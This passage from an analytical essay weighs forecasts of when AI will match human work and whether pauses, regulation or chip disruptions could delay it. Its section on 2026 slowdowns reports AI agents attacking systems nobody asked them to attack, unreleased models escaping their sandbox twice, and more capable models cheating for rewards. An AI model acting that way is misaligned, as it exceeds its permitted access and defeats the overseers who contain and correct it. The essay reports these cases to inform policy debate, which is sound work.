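Some forecasts expected faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks four of five settled predictions as misses, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that AI would outperform radiologists within five years. The website deliberately picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its tally is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Most forecasters correctly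 predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic output or employment.

### What forecasters expect now

Leaders of AI companies give some of the earliest dates. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. By minimal AGI he means AI that can do the mental tasks people can typically do, a lower standard than matching the best people. His date has hardly changed since the end of 2011, when he published a forecast for human-level AI centred on 2028.

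His fellow co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, or by late 2028 to late 2029, The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 in *"It's Soon"*. For Hassabis, AGI must have the full range of human cognitive abilities. He suggests testing this by training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In February 2024 he had predicted "AGI-like systems" by around 2030, so he too has changed his date only slightly.

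In October 2024 Yann LeCun, a well-known sceptic who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought human-level AI would take several years "if not a decade", and possibly much longer. MIRI, which wants governments to prevent superintelligence, would be surprised if it were more than twenty years away, but calls its dates a guess. According to Sarma and colleagues, the expected wait for AGI on the forecasting website Metaculus has shrunk from about fifty years to about five, even under definitions that include robotics. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

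The Forecasting Research Institute gets much later dates from its three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, described in *Introducing LEAP*. In April and May 2026, the institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, June 2026).

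Assuming that AI will reach the milestone makes the forecast dates look more certain than they are. An expert might give AI an 80% chance of reaching it this century, with a median date of 2050 if it does. That implies a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) of AI reaching the milestone by 2050.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest published set of researchers' dates, collected in 2023 from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave unaided machines a 10% chance of outperforming people at every possible task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A year earlier, the 50% date had been 2060. AI Impacts, which runs the series, polled researchers again in 2024 and summed up the results in the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

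### How wording moves the date

The 2023 survey also asked about automation in a second way, and the answers came out 69 years later. AI Impacts defines the two milestones as follows:

- *High-level machine intelligence* is AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- *Full automation of labour* is reached when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people.

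An occupation consists of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation at least as soon as they can do every task. But respondents put the date with a 50% chance at 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the second date is later because full automation also requires the economy to adopt the machines. The definition doesn't support that reading, since it covers only whether such machines could be built.

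A better explanation may be that people think of different things when they answer the two questions. AI Impacts randomly assigned each person to one version, so nobody had to reconcile answers to both. It also asked people in the occupation group about particular jobs first, such as surgeon and AI researcher. Picturing a surgeon at work probably makes the obstacles more vivid than thinking about tasks in general does.

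Even for the same milestone, forecasts depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asks some people how likely AI is to reach a milestone by a given year, and others by what year the likelihood will reach a given level. According to Sarma and colleagues, such differences in framing can shift the result by ten to fifteen years.

Analysing the survey answers adds more uncertainty. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that analysts must fit a continuous curve to each person's few answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps need judgement. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance of success within 50 years and says nothing about later dates. Their forecast reaches 50% after 97 years if the analyst assumes the chance is the same every year, but after 70 years if the analyst assumes the yearly chance starts at zero and rises steadily.

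The institute behind the LEAP panel asked people to predict how panellists would later judge the pace of AI progress, but at first it reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios themselves. The two can differ. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 30% of panellists to call it rapid, would answer 30% for the rapid scenario while giving it no chance of happening. The institute corrected the report after critics pointed this out.

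### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

People who answer a survey may differ from those who ignore it. In 2023 AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take part in its survey, and 15% did. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts tried to limit bias by paying participants, keeping the invitation vague and looking up the backgrounds of people who didn't reply. Researchers with first degrees from Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond, and those who did expected human-level AI earlier than other respondents. A representative sample might therefore have given slightly earlier dates.

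A representative sample's forecasts can still be wrong, because building AI systems and predicting the field's long-term progress are different skills. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, says there is little reason to think its forecasts are highly reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

Researchers' expectations also vary with where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from frontier AI companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth. Company researchers see unreleased models, so they may know more. But companies tend to attract people who already expect AI to transform the world, and their staff often own shares in them. Interviews with 25 people can't separate these explanations.

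Company leaders have the clearest motive to exaggerate, since high expectations attract investment, so MIRI gives their public predictions little weight. Todd's comparison suggests that, over the past 18 months, correcting for their optimism would have worked better than ignoring them. This is less reassuring about their AGI predictions, because investors can check next year's revenue but will have to wait much longer to check a claim about general intelligence. Legg's 2011 forecast is harder to dismiss as a sales pitch because it came before the present boom, although he had already co-founded DeepMind.

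### What recent errors say about distant dates

If forecasters are right about how much progress is needed but wrong about how fast it comes, their short-range errors carry over to their long-range dates. The median expert on the LEAP panel expected to wait 24 years. If progress is twice as fast as that expert assumed and remains so, the wait is 12 years. The panel also answered before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's assessment of Anthropic.

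But the recent misses provide less independent evidence than their number in the table suggests. They all come from the same 18 months and share causes, such as the rapid growth in reinforcement learning, so a forecaster who misjudged one cause would have missed on several measures at once. Eighteen months is also only 3% of fifty years, and the pace of progress can change many times in fifty years.

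Most of the forecasts that underestimated progress were also about tests with checkable answers. A forecast about every non-physical occupation also depends on work that needs judgement, and nobody has shown that forecasters underestimated progress on that work by as much. Simon and his colleagues had also seen quick progress on tasks with checkable answers, with programs that proved theorems and played simple games, and they overestimated what would follow.

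The long-range record doesn't justify a fixed correction either. Turing, Good and most of Michie's respondents predicted dates that were too early, but they made their forecasts in the field's first quarter-century, with much less evidence. The recent errors are a good reason to move present forecasts somewhat earlier and a better reason to widen their ranges. The 50% date in a large survey moved by 13 years in one year, so nobody should treat the new date as precise.

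### Which forecasts fall within fifty years

The table compares the main forecasts with Newman's date of 2075.

| Forecast | What AI must do | Includes physical work | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2026 | The mental tasks people can typically do | No | Before 2028 |
| Hassabis, 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | No | 2028–2029 |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | Outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | No | 2047, if this century |
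| LEAP experts, 2026 | The same | No | 2050, if this century |
| AI researchers, 2023, asked about tasks | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | Yes | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023, asked about occupations | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | Yes | 2116 |

Only the two survey questions cover both mental and physical work. One puts the milestone within the fifty years, and the other puts it four decades after they end. The dates from Legg, Hassabis and the LEAP panel would leave robots between 25 and almost 50 of those years to catch up on physical work.

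Newman's target also requires AI to speed up science and industry. In an earlier survey in the same series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median researcher gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and an 80% chance within thirty years. Even from 2047, the more favourable survey date, thirty years runs to 2077, which is close to the deadline for the whole target.

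The later date doesn't rule out reaching the target. The 2023 respondents asked about occupations gave a 10% chance of full automation by 2037 and 50% by 2116, and a straight line between those points gives about 30% by 2075. Davidson's method, which doesn't take into account how far AI has come, implies about a 15% chance of AGI by the same year.

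## Whether people will slow or stop AI development

Most forecasts of AI assume that people will keep trying to build it. Researchers answering the 2023 survey had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Newman's forecast in Second Thoughts holds only if the world doesn't choose to stop developing AI and no war or disaster disrupts the supply of advanced chips.

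Past progress is some evidence about what engineers can do, so it helps answer doubts about chips or diminishing returns. It is hardly any evidence about whether people will let them continue. Between 1975 and 2025 nobody with the power to halt AI research worldwide tried to, so we can't tell from the record how well progress would survive an attempt. Rapid progress may even make a halt more likely, since far more people might want to restrict a program that breaks into computers than one that stacks blocks.

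Newman's Ceres scenario doesn't resolve this doubt. Robots on an asteroid could get around human rules only once advanced AI existed and was free of tight control, and a limit on training would take effect before then.

### The slowdowns of 2026

An open letter in March 2023 asked developers to pause their largest training runs for six months, and no major developer did. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for a slowdown himself. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in an incident involving the company Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over the entire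 internet.

Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities and to use that time to make them safer, but he doesn't want to halt training. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk both responded favourably.

OpenAI had already paused its frontier training in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off system in which developers test models (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Time). OpenAI improved its security, but agents escaped again in September and it paused training a second time, according to Kahn (2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*).

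Anthropic's delays are very short compared with fifty years. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (Parekh, 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). Less than two months after Amodei's September essay, METR reported that progress at his company had roughly doubled in speed.

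Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI want to go much further and stop training new models. Mills (2026) reports this in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many staff no longer believe the unreleased models can be released safely, though some think the problem is fixable. OpenAI told Axios its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it may hold back even at a cost, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

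If companies stop releasing their best models but keep using them for research, the public will see slower progress even though the best models keep improving. Only limits on training or internal use would delay the AI that Newman has in mind.

### A limit on prediction error

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they could monitor their models better. He would define the limits partly by log-perplexity, another name for a model's loss. He expects new "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a model at that level typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 50%.

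Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and to raise the limit as safety methods improve. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

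Companies can't directly compare their models' losses per token, because they cut text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict text equally well, with a loss of 0.96 per word. If the first uses 1.2 tokens per word, its loss is 0.8 per token. If the second uses 1.6, its loss is 0.6, so only the second would appear to have crossed a limit of 0.7. Developers could solve this by measuring loss per character on the same text.

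On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He also warned that loss misses much of what makes models capable, because it ignores reinforcement learning, and that companies could easily game it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If those scores are on Epoch AI's index, the gap equals about 19 months of progress at the recent pace.

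A limit on loss alone would therefore encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning. That could make models harder to control, since Mills reports that more capable models become better at cheating to earn their rewards. A workable agreement would need several measures, and the companies would have to negotiate each one.

### Legislation after the midterm elections

Amodei's November essay proposes a federal law with five elements, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators with employee-like access, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for the speed limit, several times longer than Anthropic's own wait. He also wants states to still be able to pass stricter laws in most areas.

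Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. The newsletter Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, and that pro-safety campaign groups had done well while the industry's had done poorly. But President Trump would still have to sign any bill, unless two-thirds of both houses overrode his veto. In June, Amodei (2026) warned in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI could change completely in that time.

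If Congress passed all five elements, AI development would probably slow down and face closer inspection, but none of the elements is a permanent ban.

### Whether a pause could hold

A company that stops while its rivals continue loses customers and investors. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and some employees told Axios they feared that executives would put profit before safety. Companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law, so Amodei says that some kinds of coordination will need government support. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself at all. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals when Amodei proposed a slowdown, and slowing down could help preserve that lead.

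Governments have a similar problem, because each may fear that another will build powerful AI first. Amodei argues that the United States has enough of a lead over China to take reasonable precautions, and can slow China in other ways. He supports three bills on controlling chips. Lifland and colleagues are less confident about the lead. They think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, which is one reason they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

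The small number of leading developers makes a deal easier. If each company independently has a 90% chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all of them do is 59% with five companies and 0.5% with fifty. The companies' decisions aren't actually independent, because one defection would give the others a reason to follow, but a smaller group still has fewer possible defectors.

Someone also has to check what the companies do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, who would monitor how much research AI does and how well people oversee it. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. METR's autumn assessment shows the promise and difficulty of such checks, since its staff got deep access but couldn't publish most of their best evidence.

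Checking rival states is harder. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly built an enormous programme to make them. Western governments learned its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. A gigawatt data centre is much easier to find than a germ laboratory, which helps as long as frontier training needs one. But better methods would gradually remove that advantage by reducing the computing needed. If they kept cutting it threefold a year, a result that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10²² in ten years, which a single H100 running at full speed could do in about 200 days. Methods would improve more slowly if the pause also restricted experiments, but a fixed limit on computing would still become less effective over time.

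Some scientific restraints have held. In 1974 biologists paused certain gene-splicing experiments over safety fears, and in 1975 they resumed most of the work under new rules. The restraint on cloning people has lasted much longer. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and thirty years later nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a person. But few people want a human clone, whereas companies expect to earn trillions of dollars from AI. Gene-splicing is the closer parallel in that respect, and it suggests a short pause that ends in regulation.

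A serious accident could change this. The incidents of 2026 did little lasting damage, yet they led the heads of the leading companies to ask for limits. An attack that killed people or shut down a country's banks could produce much stronger public demands, and governments might then accept sacrifices they would now refuse.

### A break in the chip supply

War or disaster could stop progress without anyone deciding to stop it. In *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (2021), Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association found that Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for making the most advanced logic chips in 2019, and South Korea had the other 8%. Taiwan's share has probably fallen since then, because its main chipmaker, TSMC, now also makes advanced chips in Arizona, but most production is still in Taiwan, which China claims as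 its territory.

The same study estimated that replacing Taiwan's contract chip factories would take at least three years and $350 billion. That estimate may be optimistic for the most advanced chips. TSMC announced its Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, with help from engineers and suppliers from Taiwan. A war could cut off that help and leave investors with less money for new factories. But AI companies could outbid most other buyers for whatever supply remained. A delay of three to ten years seems a reasonable guess.

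AI research wouldn't stop completely in the meantime. Existing chips would keep working for several years, and researchers would keep improving their methods, though with less computing power for experiments.

Natural disasters are probably a smaller threat. After a powerful earthquake in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its chipmaking tools running again within ten hours. If ASML could no longer make its printing machines, that could be worse than losing Taiwan's factories, because no other company makes them. ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006, and chips made with the technique did not reach phones until 2019. A successor could build on what ASML learned, so it would probably need less than thirteen years.

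### What a delay does to the forecast

Suppose AI has the same chance p of reaching the target in every year that people work on it. If a delay of D years stops all progress at the start, the chance of reaching the target within H years is

1 − (1 − p)^(H − D).

The table compares a fairly optimistic value of p with a pessimistic one.

| Delay | Working years left out of 5 | Working years left out of 50 | Chance within 50 years, if p is 5% | Chance within 50 years, if p is 1% |
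|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 50 | 92% | 39% |
| 5 years | 0 | 45 | 90% | 36% |
| 10 years | 0 | 40 | 87% | 33% |
| 20 years | 0 | 30 | 79% | 26% |

A five-year delay reduces the chance of success within five years from 23% or 5% to zero, but barely changes the fifty-year chance. A forecast of 2027 fails if development stops for five years, while the 2047 date from the 2023 survey would still fall before the 2075 deadline after a twenty-year delay. But if AI would otherwise reach the target in 2070, close to the deadline, a ten-year delay would make Newman wrong.

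A pause may also delay progress by less than its length. If price-performance keeps doubling every 2.2 years during a five-year pause in training, the same budget will buy about 4.8 times as much computing when the pause ends. That is roughly one year of growth in training compute at the current rate, so developers could immediately make up one of the five lost years. A long pause could instead delay progress by more than its length if investors leave and experienced teams break up. Nuclear power plant construction in the United States, for example, never returned to its earlier pace.

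A complete stop would have to last more than 28 years to push a date of 2047 past 2075. If it had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 24% chance of lasting 28 years (0.95²⁸). With a 2% chance of collapse each year, it would have a 57% chance. People who expect a halt to make the fifty-year forecast wrong need to explain why it would survive changes of government and repeated temptations to cheat. A ban might become easier to maintain once people got used to it, as happened with human cloning.

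A permanent speed limit would cause a delay that keeps growing. Suppose a new generation of models takes six months, and a 90-day wait stretches that to nine. If nothing else moved forward during the wait, progress would run at two-thirds of its former pace, and the 21 years from 2026 to 2047 would become about 31, ending in 2057 or 2058. To move the date past 2075, a speed limit would have to hold progress below about 43% of its former pace for half a century.
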